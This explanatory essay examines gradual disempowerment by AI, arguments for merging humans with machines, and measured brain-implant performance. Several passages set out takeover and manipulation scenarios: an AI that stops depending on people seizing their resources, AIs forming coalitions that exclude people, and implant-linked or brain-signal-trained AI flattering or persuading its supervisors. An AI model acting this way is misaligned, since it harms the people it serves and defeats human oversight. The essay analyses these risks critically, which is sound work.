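Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions doesn't reliably favour the public. People usually expect one institution to restrain another. For example, voters can make the state tax AI companies, and the state can restrict manipulative media. But tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both policy and public attitudes.

A remedy in one domain may also make people rely more on another. A basic income, for instance, would make citizens more dependent on the state at a time when it needed them less. A government that controlled media to protect citizens from AI propaganda would gain power over what they heard about the government.

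This difficulty is real, but remedies may still work. Public pensions also make people depend on the state, yet pensioners are among the voters politicians find hardest to defy. The outcome depends on whether people can still organise and remove a government, which they can do as long as elections decide who holds power.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That progress is open to doubt because AI companies currently rely on courts, power grids, engineers and international trade. If institutions decayed badly, AI development might stall before AI could replace everyone. The stall would interrupt disempowerment, but people would hardly choose institutional decay as a safeguard.

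### Whether institutions were ever aligned

Critics in 2026 questioned the premise that institutions now serve people fairly well. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published a study of 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002. They found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no effect on policy once they allowed for what rich people and organised interests wanted. Others replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on most of the questions, so average citizens often got what they wanted anyway.

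If Gilens and Page are right, American workers had little say over policy while the economy fully needed them. Being needed therefore gave them less political influence than the argument suggests, and they would have less of it to lose to AI. But being needed still earned them wages, and some of what they got from politics may have come from interests they shared with the rich. Those interests could diverge once the rich no longer needed healthy, educated workers.

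The objection also weakens any remedy that relies on the public to notice the problem. In an international survey of adult skills, the share of Americans at or below the bottom literacy level rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. AI dependence can't explain most of that rise, since ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions are aligned to some degree, not that they are just. Their argument still holds if institutions were less aligned to begin with, but their hope that people can still correct course seems less justified.

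### Rights, property and personal AI

People might keep their influence without being useful if the law protected their votes and property. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) sets out when this would work if the AI didn't care about people. The protection holds only while

the AI's dependence on people + the cost of conflict to the AI > the share of resources people need.

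Suppose people need 5% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI would lose 4% by doing without them and 3% by fighting them, taking their share would lose it 7% to gain 5%, so it does better to leave them alone. Once it can do without them at no loss, it loses only the 3% and gains by taking their resources. If the economy grew enormously, people might need only 1%, which would make them safe again. But the loss from fighting them might also shrink relative to what the AI could produce.

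Courts could punish an AI that broke the rules, which would give it a reason to avoid conflict. But someone has to enforce the judgment, and if that is another AI, people are safe only if it cares about them. A constraint built into the AI itself would be a form of alignment. So the law can't replace alignment, although it can affect which AIs' alignment matters most.

Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, who notes that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its great initial wealth. But many aristocratic families kept their houses and lived well for generations. This precedent suggests that ownership might protect ordinary shareholders' standard of living but probably not their influence.

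Personal AI delegates are a more active defence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that such systems could represent people's interests and still keep up with other AIs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains the idea with the example of a parent who hires a security guard to protect her children. The guard does the work, but the parent's values direct it. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), he grants that human labour will be uncompetitive in the long run but argues that human values could still compete if capable AIs served those values.

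The bookkeeper's delegate could read a 3,000-page bill, object to the clause that hurts her and coordinate with a million other delegates. This answers the complaint that people are too slow, but it doesn't give her anything to bargain with. A company with a thousand times her computing power would also have better delegates. And she would have to trust hers, since she couldn't check most of what it did.

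### Whether competition selects against human values

Carlsmith gave the talk in July 2025 at the first of a series of workshops on what civilisation might look like after AGI. In it, he asks whether good values would lose even if everybody had a faithful delegate. He separates two similar-looking problems because they need different solutions.

In an arms race, both sides would rather spend less on weapons, but neither dares to stop. Since both would gain from an agreement, Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology for making and checking agreements would help. He is more worried about competitors who don't want an agreement. Most groups that want resources want them for something, such as gardens or monuments, so they can all gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they use them at the end. The strategy-stealing assumption is that good values are no disadvantage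 in this competition, because people who hold them can copy any strategy that works.

The assumption fails if some agents want only to grow. Carlsmith calls them locusts, a term he later regretted. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn 10% a year. The locusts reinvest everything, while the others spend a tenth of their earnings on music, leisure and looking after the weak, so their wealth grows at 9%. The locusts have about two and a half times as much as the others after a century, and nearly a hundred times after five centuries.

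The slower group would still be more than five thousand times richer after the first century than when it began. Whether that is a tragedy depends on whether it can defend what it has. If defence is easy, it can live as it likes with a shrinking share. But if attacking is easier, it has to arm itself too, and can't negotiate an end to the race with opponents who value weapons and growth for their own sake. Those with good values might also lose because they refuse to lie or have frail human bodies to protect.

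Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require limits on this kind of competition, such as a ban on creating agents that want only power. He finds such limits frightening too, because an authority strong enough to prevent every dangerous competitor could become a tyranny or stop all change.

Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, is more hopeful about competition. He points out that human kindness evolved under fierce competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. Competition also doesn't always produce one winning type. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean and remain diverse, partly because when any species becomes common, others benefit from specialising against it.

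Cooperation, however, requires agents to have roughly equal power, gain from dealing with one another, communicate, remember who cheated and be able to punish cheats. In a standard example from game theory, two traders each earn 3 per deal if both are honest. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns 5 once, and after that the partner retaliates and each earns 1 per deal. If the chance of another deal is always w, honesty earns 3/(1−w) in total on average and cheating earns 5 + w/(1−w), so honesty earns at least as much when w is at least one half. If the victim is too weak to retaliate or walk away, the cheat earns 5 every time, so cheating earns more than honesty however long they deal with each other.

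AIs might satisfy these conditions among themselves better than people do. Millidge expects them to have better memories, exchange thoughts directly and perhaps inspect each other's minds for deceit. But AIs far more powerful than people would have no such reason to be honest with them. One commenter on the talk similarly said that machines could develop trust, affection and coalitions that exclude people. Companies also have reputations and keep agreements, but a world containing only companies would have nobody to enjoy the benefits.

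Care might tie institutions to human needs where equal power can't. Richard Ngo, another speaker at the first workshop, proposed aiming for healthy unequal relations like those between parent and child, according to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*. Parents look after a baby because they already love it, not because it can retaliate. Researchers would have to give AI something equivalent to that love, which is again the problem of alignment.

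The organisers don't claim to have an answer. One of them, *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author David Duvenaud, wrote in his summary of the first workshop that the best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". The organisers announced a third workshop for May 2026 in Berkeley, partly on how political systems could adapt once people are no longer necessary.

Millidge suggests that people should join the society of AIs through brain-computer interfaces, so that they could exchange thoughts with AIs directly instead of through slow speech. That might meet his condition about communication, but it would meet his condition about power only if the connected people also had something that the AIs needed or couldn't simply take.

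## The argument that people must merge with machines

Millidge suggests brain-computer interfaces so that people and AIs can cooperate. Other advocates think people must merge with machines, because anyone who doesn't will lose their influence and perhaps their life.

### From Licklider to Neuralink

The hope of joining brain and computer began with a modest proposal in J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). Licklider, an American psychologist, reported that he had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. Once he spent hours converting six sets of measurements into comparable form, then needed only seconds to compare them. He wanted computers to do this preparation while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results. He hoped that brains and computers would soon be "coupled together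 very tightly", but he asked for shared computers, larger memories and better programming languages, none of which required surgery.

He also expected the partnership to be temporary. He conceded that machines would one day do most thinking alone, and cited an Air Force study group that did not expect them to do much of military importance before 1980. If the partnership took five years to build, about fifteen years would remain to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

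In a 1993 paper, "The Coming Technological Singularity", the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. One route he described was an interface between person and computer so close that the user would count as superhuman. He thought this might be easier than building a mind from nothing, and he suggested letting teams of people and computers into chess tournaments as an early experiment. He also worried that enhancing individuals would create a sinister elite.

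The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more optimistic. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels to connect people's neurons to computers. He thought that by 2045 the machine part of human intelligence would far exceed the biological part. He still called the result human, because he saw extending ourselves with tools as the most human thing we do.

Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, that merging had already started. He observed that phones tell people what to do and when, that social media feeds determine how they feel, and that people then improve the software that affects them. He admitted that he had been getting "extremely addicted to the internet". These are odd examples for someone who recommends merging, since they describe people losing control of themselves to software. Altman also used the word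 loosely, saying that a merge might mean electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. Such a friendship would not count as merging in the sense used here.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman, started the brain implant company Neuralink in 2016. According to the news site Teslarati, he argued at a summit in Dubai in early 2017 that people would have to merge with machines to stay relevant. He said the obstacle was "mostly about the bandwidth", meaning the speed of the connection between brain and computer, particularly the speed of output. A person can read a page much faster than she can type one. The same year, he told the writer Tim Urban that people who were left behind might live like house cats, and that this would be one of the better outcomes. In an interview for Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that people must merge with machines to overcome the "existential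 threat" of AI.

Neuralink's devices are a long way from merging people's minds with AI. In *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes Noland Arbaugh, who in January 2024 became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. Arbaugh is paralysed from the neck down and uses the implant to move a cursor, in place of a stick he used to hold in his mouth. Vance writes that Arbaugh has AI "fused right into his brain", but the implant does no thinking for him.

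### The premises

Together these writings suggest an argument with four premises.

1. AI will surpass unaided people in whatever gives influence, such as earning, inventing, persuading and fighting.
2. People who fall behind will lose their influence or their safety.
3. Merging would give people abilities comparable to the AI's.
4. The merged being would still be one of us.

If all four are true, merging would help. But showing that people *must* merge also requires showing that nothing else would work, including a halt like the one Aguirre proposes. Altman thought that superhuman AI "probably cannot be stopped", because scientists eventually make whatever physics allows. But physics also allows human cloning, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues on more practical grounds that limiting AI would take unprecedented government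 surveillance and coercion, so people will probably "roll the dice" and will then need to fuse with machines to keep their grasp on the world.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) criticizes writers on this subject for nearly always treating the merge as inevitable and assuming it will happen at scale. Even some people who build AI reject this fatalism. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced in late 2026 that superintelligence was arriving but also urged the industry to question whether it was inevitable.

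Advocates also disagree about what merging is for. Musk's talk of relevance suggests that people should merge to compete with AI. Altman wants people and AI to share the same interests. Saturnin Pugnet, in the manifesto *Phase Lock* (October 2026), wants people to connect their brains to AI so that they can supervise it. How much each premise matters depends on which of these aims an advocate has.

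| Premise | To compete | To share interests | To supervise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses unaided people | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Those left behind lose out | Needed | Needed, because two species would fight | Needed, because nobody could steer the AI |
| Merging gives comparable ability | Needed in full | Not needed, but merging must make both sides care about each other | Only enough to understand and overrule the AI |
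| The merged being is one of us | Needed | Needed | Needed for the supervisors |

### What happens to people who do not merge

Suppose the bookkeeper refuses an implant and her neighbour accepts one. Whether she suffers for it depends mostly on the AI.

If the most powerful AI is aligned with what people want, a person without an implant is safe without being its equal, just as a patient doesn't have to know as much as her surgeon. It could protect her house and her church whether or not she had electrodes in her head. If the AI is hostile and tries to take the land, it has no reason to spare a neighbour who has an implant, because he is in its way too. He may even be in more danger, because the implant gives the AI a route into his brain.

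So merging would have to matter in some case between these. AI systems might obey their owners, and merged people might use them to outbid, outvote or outwit everyone else. The second premise is much more plausible in this case. But then the threat to the bookkeeper comes from her neighbour rather than from AI, and a law might protect her from him just as effectively as an implant. An implant would also give her an advantage only until everybody on the street had one, and then they would all depend on whoever maintained the implants.

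This dependence weakens the premise about ability too. In *Lieber Elon Musk, ein Gott, der eine Steckdose braucht, ist kein Gott!*, David Berger (2026), a religious critic, argues that merging repeats the sin of the Tower of Babel. He also makes the practical point, which doesn't depend on theology, that a power cut would leave a person with her natural mind but take away everything the cloud had added. He then asks who would control the infrastructure. If her added intelligence ran on a company's servers, the company could raise the price, change the software or cut her off, and she would have about as much influence over it as a good customer has.

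The case for gradual disempowerment is the best support for the second premise. But in that account, being needed protects people, and a merged person is needed only if her brain still adds something to what the machine can do.

### Whether merging would come in time

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks a human merged with an AI would not add anything for long. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he notes that for about ten years after the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone. Today the grandmaster adds nothing. Alexander allows that there might be a similar period when hybrids of people and AI outperform either alone, but he expects it to be over before anybody knows how to merge. After that, a few eccentric rich people might merge and end up slightly less far behind the AIs than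 everyone else.

Simple arithmetic shows why a hybrid might lag so badly. Suppose that a machine works s times faster than a brain, and that a merged person's brain must still do a fraction f of the steps in a job while the machine waits. The hybrid is then faster than the brain alone by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose the machine is a million times faster than the bookkeeper's brain, and her brain does only 1% of a job that used to take her 100 hours. Her part takes one hour, and the machine does the rest in about a third of a second. She is now a hundred times faster than before, but a machine that did the whole job would be ten thousand times faster still. She could get within a factor of two of that machine only if her brain did no more than about a millionth of the work.

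If people merge with machines in order to compete, the hybrid falls further behind the more the brain contributes, but the less it contributes, the harder it is to say that the bookkeeper is competing at all. Kurzweil would let the machine part grow until it did nearly everything, but the argument would then depend entirely on the fourth premise. Alexander raises the same objection to surgery. He thinks truly merging with AI would mean rewiring every part of the brain, until it was unclear in what sense it was still yours. A mere interface would be like having a calculator in your head, which is hardly better than having one in your hand.

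Part of his case is weaker. He says that people have never merged with their tools, and that surgeons could implant guns in people's arms but sensibly don't. But over a million people have cochlear implants, which turn sound into signals in the hearing nerve. People do put a machine inside the body when it does something there that it couldn't do outside. Advocates of merging need to name a machine that would do this for healthy people.

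Chess may also be a misleading example, because it has a fixed goal. In most of life someone has to decide what is worth doing, and people might keep adding value by deciding. The record of human-AI teams is the evidence for how long that could last. But people can tell a machine their goals by speaking, so even if human judgement stayed valuable forever, that alone wouldn't give anyone a reason to have an implant.

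The best reply to Alexander is that people have no time to merge first if AI that can improve itself arrives soon, and much less reason to hurry if it is several decades away. Altman reported in 2017 that most guesses in Silicon Valley about when people would merge or be surpassed fell between 2025 and 2075. Wang expects AI that can improve itself soon and thinks that what people do over the next year will have great consequences. Neuralink took more than seven years from its founding to reach its first patient. Capable AI might bring merging decades earlier by speeding up neuroscience, and people could have a while to merge if AI then progressed slowly. However, the AI has to be good enough to work out how the brain works but not yet good enough to do without it, and surgeons would still have to wait and see how their patients fared.

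### Merging so that people and AI want the same things

Altman reasoned that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He therefore called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", with humans and machines on a single team whose members all care about one another. Alexander's objection is weaker against this version of the argument, because a team can include slow members.

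Joining two parties doesn't give them the same interests. People share a species, a country and sometimes a home, and still fight over land and money. Two parties can also get along without being joined. Licklider's model for symbiosis was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce and the insect needs the tree for food, so they get along well as separate organisms.

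Altman's picture also assumes that the machines will want to bring us with them, as Hudson (2017) remarked in *We're not in the merge*. A superintelligence that wants to dominate the planet has little reason to merge with billions of people who think more slowly than it does. If it is willing to merge with them, it already cares about people, and there is no conflict for the merge to prevent. Anyone would be wise to find out which kind of AI they were dealing with before connecting their brain to it. That means researchers would have to solve much of alignment before anyone could safely merge, so merging cannot replace alignment.

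An advocate could reply that AI need never exist as a separate party. Engineers might build it from the start as part of particular people, with no goals of its own, just as the part of the brain that handles speech has no plans separate from its owner's. This is probably the most attractive form of the idea, but it would fail if even one company built separate AI agents, and many now do.

Altman seems to have moved toward a simpler view. The Nation (2026) reports that in May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them, and contrasts this with his 2017 post. The two statements are compatible if the tools are a step towards the merge. But if AI stays a tool, there is no rival species, and his original reason for merging no longer applies.

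### Merging to supervise AI

Pugnet starts from what he calls the bandwidth problem. AI keeps getting more capable, but people still direct it through keyboards, screens and clicks, so their ability to understand and govern it falls behind. He sees two remedies. "Alignment-by-control" restrains AI from outside, and he thinks it can work for the next few years. "Alignment-by-integration" connects human values and intentions directly to the machine, and he believes only this will last. He says people must settle the terms before AI becomes too powerful to steer, because they will have no further say afterward. He calls the period before that point the Phase Lock Window.

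In his account, brain-computer interfaces would provide brain recordings that serve as a blueprint for an aligned intelligence. The interfaces would also let AI learn people's wants from their brains instead of inferring them from what people write and make. They would give people a wider channel for information, so people could give and receive more of it.

As a reason to merge, this has an advantage over competition, because a supervisor doesn't have to match the AI at everything, only notice when it is doing something wrong and stop it. Still, each of the three functions has a weakness. A human brain is a doubtful blueprint for alignment, since tyrants also have human brains. Learning from brain signals may repeat a problem AI companies already have with user ratings. The bookkeeper's brain might show pleasure at a flattering answer that she would reject if she thought about it, and an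 AI trained on that pleasure would learn to flatter her.

A brain implant with a wider channel would let a supervisor send an AI more instructions a minute, but it wouldn't help her know which ones to send. If an AI proposes a new design for the country's power grid, she needs to understand the design, which takes time even if the pages reach her instantly. How much an implant could speed this up is partly something researchers can measure. An implant that let the AI explain itself directly to her neurons might also let it persuade her that way, which would undermine her supervision.

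Even if the brain data proved valuable, most people would not have to provide it. Researchers could record some thousands of volunteers, perhaps without surgery. Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology, develops devices that read a person's mental state from outside the skull while she does something else. If he is right about what they can do, a headset would be enough. In Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here’s how*, he calls such devices the "only promising technology" for solving alignment, but he co-founded a company that makes them, so the claim needs independent support. The podcast's summary also mentions the risk that social networks could use people's unconscious brain reactions to manipulate them.

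Pugnet's argument therefore supports research on brain signals, and possibly implants for a small number of supervisors, but it doesn't show that the bookkeeper needs an implant. If supervisors did need implants, the few people who had them would hold power over the systems everyone else relied on, and would resemble the elite that Vinge feared.

### What "superhuman" measures

The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the first premise, or at least to its usual wording. In a 2024 essay for the magazine *Noema*, she criticizes the habit of calling AI "superhuman" because it produces more or better output. OpenAI, for example, defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. By this standard, a person is a device for completing tasks, and a machine that does them better is superhuman. Vallor thinks the standard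 leaves out most of human intelligence, including feeling, caring for others and taking responsibility for one's actions.

One reply is that influence may still depend on output. A tank can clear a square of people even though it has no feelings and takes no responsibility. If AI can invent, persuade and fight better than people, whoever controls it will have power over people far wiser and kinder than they are, which is enough for the first premise to hold.

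Vallor's objection does more damage to the later steps of the argument. Musk speaks of staying relevant, but the bookkeeper is relevant to her father because she is his daughter, and working faster would not make her more relevant to him. Being outperformed gives her no reason to think that she is defective and needs an upgrade. And if people judged merging only by her output, they would call it a success even if it left her indifferent to her children.

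### Whether the merged would still be human

Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, rejects the fourth premise. Altman has described the good outcome of superintelligence as almost too good to talk about sensibly and the bad one as "lights out for all of us". Torres argues in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* that the good outcome would also eliminate humanity, because merging would replace our species with something else.

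Merging with machines might end the human species without killing anyone. A species can end because its members die, or because their descendants gradually change until biologists would give them another name, which is sometimes called pseudoextinction. If a person merged willingly and kept her memories, attachments and sense of humor, it would be hard to say that anyone had died. Whether this also holds for someone who exists only as a copied mind is a harder question about identity.

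This reply works only if people are free to refuse, and under the second premise, those who refuse would lose their influence or safety. If a bookkeeper took an implant because she would otherwise lose her vote and her house, the fact that she chose it should not reassure Torres. So the stronger the case that people must merge, the weaker this reply becomes. Torres has much less to object to in a world where some people merge and the rest can carry on unharmed.

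Alexander would be readier to accept AI as humanity's heir if it were conscious, consisted of distinct individuals and cared about art and philosophy. He would still resist if it took over by force. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the planet. People would be right to fight the aliens, even if the aliens were more advanced, because people have a right to their lives, liberty and property. The same reasoning applies to merged people who push others aside.

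Musk has lately made it less clear whether he wants people to be part of the future at all. Arena's *The Silicon Man* recounts that in 2014 Musk hoped humanity was not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", though he thought it increasingly probable. A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's main system at startup and then has nothing more to do. In April 2025 Musk repeated the prediction without expressing the hope. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

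Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) reads this as successionism, the belief that humanity is a stepping stone to a worthier successor. The magazine asked Musk's company xAI whether this was its policy and got no immediate answer. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) is more cautious and says that Musk recast an old warning as a possible success while continuing to warn about the risks of AI. Arena's essay, which appeared before the October post, offers a kinder reading. It points out that a bootloader is not necessarily deleted, and it compares humanity to immigrants who gave up their old culture so that their children could have a better life.

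One sentence on social media isn't enough to establish what Musk believes. He may have meant only that if people are a bootloader, they could at least be a successful one. But by that sentence's standard, the spread of superintelligence is a success whether or not any people come along, whereas the immigrants' children were still people. A bootloader also doesn't merge with the system it loads. In his 2017 post, Altman wrote that humanity would end up as the "biological bootloader" if it failed to merge.

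Later that month Musk told his biographer Walter Isaacson that he found it hard to imagine people staying in control if there were a million times more digital than biological intelligence. "So I hope the AI is nice to us," he said, according to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026). At that ratio, even if every living person merged with machines, human brains would supply only about a millionth of the total intelligence, and people would still depend on the rest to treat them well.

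## How much a brain implant could add

Musk said in 2017 that the obstacle to merging was mostly the speed of the connection between brain and computer. Neuralink has since put implants in more than 30 people, so there are now measurements of that speed. It is less clear how much a faster connection would help someone like the bookkeeper, who can already type and talk.

### From brain cells to a cursor

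When a person moves her hand, cells in the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement, fire brief electrical pulses called spikes. Many of these cells still fire when a person tries to move a paralysed hand. An implant picks up the spikes through electrodes, tiny metal contacts close to the cells. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Brochure* (2023) describes a device with 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, each thinner than a human hair. A surgeon sets the device into the skull, and a robot inserts the threads into the brain.

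A program called a decoder turns the spikes into movement on a screen. According to Neuralink, the decoder for a monkey that played the video game Pong counted the recent spikes on each electrode every 25 milliseconds, multiplied each count by a weight and added up the results to get the cursor's speed in each direction. Real decoders use hundreds of electrodes, but suppose there are only two. Electrode A picks up more spikes when the user tries to move right, and electrode B when she tries to move left. If each spike at A moves the cursor one pixel to the right and each spike at B moves it one pixel to the left, then five spikes at A and two at B move it three pixels to the right.

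To find the weights, engineers ask the user to try to follow a moving target while the software records which electrodes respond. This is called calibration, and users have to repeat it because the signals drift. An electrode may shift slightly, losing one cell's signal and picking up another's.

### Cursor scores

Neuralink tests its users with Webgrid, a game in which one square of a grid lights up and the player clicks it as fast as possible. The score is in bits per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so choosing among eight options takes three bits. *webgrid eval*, a program for testing how well AI models play the game, gives the formula for the score as

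bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds,

where N is the number of squares. If a player faces 900 squares and gets 50 right and 2 wrong in 60 seconds, log₂(899) is about 9.81 and the net rate is 48/60, or 0.8 per second. The score is therefore about 7.8 bits per second. Neuralink's *Play Webgrid* adds that the number of click types also counts, so this is the formula for the simplest version.

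Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that Arbaugh, the first person to receive the implant, scored 4.6 in his first research session. Some of the threads then slipped out of his brain, and his best daily score fell to about 2. He put the loss at 85% of the threads, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. Engineers rewrote the software, and he later reached 8.0 with the few electrodes that still worked. So a better decoder can make up for many lost electrodes, at least for moving a cursor.

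Later users have done better. In October 2026, Neuralink announced a new record of 11.32, which it said was better than most able-bodied people manage, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026). The outlet notes that nobody has independently checked the comparison. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which relays the company's figures, puts ordinary mouse users at 8 to 10.

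| Player | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Arbaugh, first session | 4.6 |
| Arbaugh, by May 2024 | 8.0 |
| Able-bodied people with a mouse | 8 to 10 |
| Neuralink's eighth participant | 10.39 |
| Implant record, October 2026 | 11.32 |
| A Neuralink employee with a mouse | 17.1 |

The record is a comparison between the best implant user and typical mouse users. The employee's 17.1 bits per second, on a grid of 35 by 35 squares, is about 100 squares a minute, while 11.32 on the same grid would be about 66. Implants have roughly caught up with the mouse, which is remarkable for people who cannot move their hands, but anyone who can already use a mouse would gain little.

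The score also measures pointing rather than thinking, because the game shows the player which square to click. In an example from *webgrid eval*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.16, though this AI model can draft a contract in seconds.

Other parts of the October announcement probably matter more for daily life than the record. Neuralink used 50,000 hours of its participants' recordings to train a model that turns drifting signals into stable ones. For some users, calibration fell from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. The company also moved a model from one participant to another with 99% of it unchanged, and the transferred model beat the second person's existing decoder, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. If such transfers work for most people, new users could start with much less training.

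On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved LINK, a pivotal trial of its brain implant. Neuralink still cannot sell the implant, but the results of a pivotal trial could support a request to do so. The trial will test whether people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, can use the implant to control digital devices and live more independently, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). Silverman (2026) notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the announcement did not give the number of participants or the length of the trial.

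### Speech from the brain

Speech decoders work on the same principle but record from the brain areas that control the lips, tongue and larynx. The user tries to speak, even if no sound comes out. Most decoders first estimate which speech sounds she is attempting, and a language model then picks the most likely words, much as a phone corrects typing errors. A synthetic voice can read the result aloud.

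The most convincing case is Casey Harrell, who has ALS and received his implant from researchers at the University of California, Davis. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he used it independently every day for two years and worked full time. Many earlier results came from sessions with researchers present, so his two years of use at home are better evidence about ordinary life than another speed record would be. But he is only one patient, and others may not do as well.

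Neuralink's speech trial has produced a faster but less accurate result. One participant reached 75 words a minute in his first week, with an error rate of 5.8%, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). That is about half the speed of ordinary conversation, and roughly four words a minute are wrong.

People can also type by trying to move their fingers. In the BrainGate trial, a decoder predicted which key on an ordinary keyboard each attempted movement was aimed at. One participant reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of the words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Participants calibrated the decoder by copying as few as 30 sentences. Its top speed was 110 characters a minute, compared with 90 for an earlier BrainGate decoder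 that read attempted handwriting, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

Decoders are improving partly because engineers can now train them on recordings from many brains. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* describes a network that learned from 367 hours of brain recordings from people and monkeys before its makers adapted it to turn brain signals for speech directly into sentences. What it learned carried over to imagined speech.

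Imagined speech would be less tiring than attempted speech, but it is also more private. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford decoded sentences that paralysed people imagined saying, getting about three words in four right at best. The decoder could also pick up numbers that participants were counting silently and had not meant to communicate. The team therefore tried a password that the user had to think of before decoding began.

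All these implants are for people with paralysis or lost speech. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active trials for both groups and an upcoming one for people with severe vision loss, but none for healthy people who want to work faster. The results therefore show what an implant can restore, and any estimate of how much it could add for a healthy person is an inference.

### Reading the brain without opening it

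A healthy person might accept a device that needed no brain surgery. Meta's Brain2Qwerty system needs none, but it isn't yet useful to people who can type. Meta trained it on about 22,000 sentences typed by nine volunteers, who each spent ten hours in a machine that measured the magnetic fields of their brains. Such machines fill a room and need heavy shielding, and the volunteers' keyboard already recorded every letter that Meta was trying to decode. The research may one day help people who can't type.

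Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, hopes to use molecules and ultrasound instead of putting electrodes in brain tissue. In January 2026, it announced that it had raised about $250 million, with OpenAI as the largest investor. When it launched, it had not shown a working device in a person.

Experiments have shown that part of the idea works. Active brain regions draw in more blood, and ultrasound can detect the change. In a 2024 study involving some of Merge Labs' founders, monkeys used this signal to choose among as many as eight directions on a screen. The same year, a related team measured brain activity in a man who had needed skull surgery after an injury, using a plastic window in his skull, while he played a video game and a guitar. Bone weakens and distorts ultrasound, so these experiments needed an opening or a window. Blood flow also lags behind the spikes by a second or more,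 whereas a user of Neuralink's implant can click a square in less than a second. Merge Labs may find a way round both problems, since its molecules are meant to make brain activity easier to detect, but it has not yet shown that it can.

### Ten bits per second

Even with a perfect connection, a person could send only as much as she had decided to say. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people make such decisions at about 10 bits per second.

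*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) uses typing to explain the task-relevant information rate, which is the number of bits per second by which a person's choices determine the outcome of a task. Which key a typist presses counts as information because it changes the text, but how hard they press it does not. A very good typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Readers of English can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit, and the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second.

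Very different tasks give similar figures. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A champion who solves it blindfolded first studies it for about five and a half seconds, so he takes in about 12 bits per second.

A person who speaks 150 words a minute produces about 12 bits per second, counted the same way as for typing, and Neuralink's speech decoder produces about 6. If the bookkeeper types 40 words a minute, she produces about 3, so she could roughly quadruple her rate by dictating.

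Some of the disagreement about the 10-bit figure comes from how researchers count bits. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite measurements of about 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading. The speech figure accounts for how predictable each syllable is from the one before, but not for the predictability of whole sentences, which would lower it. Xie and Alanwar consider all such estimates accurate only to within about a factor of ten. That precision is enough here, because advocates of merging hope for gains much larger than that.

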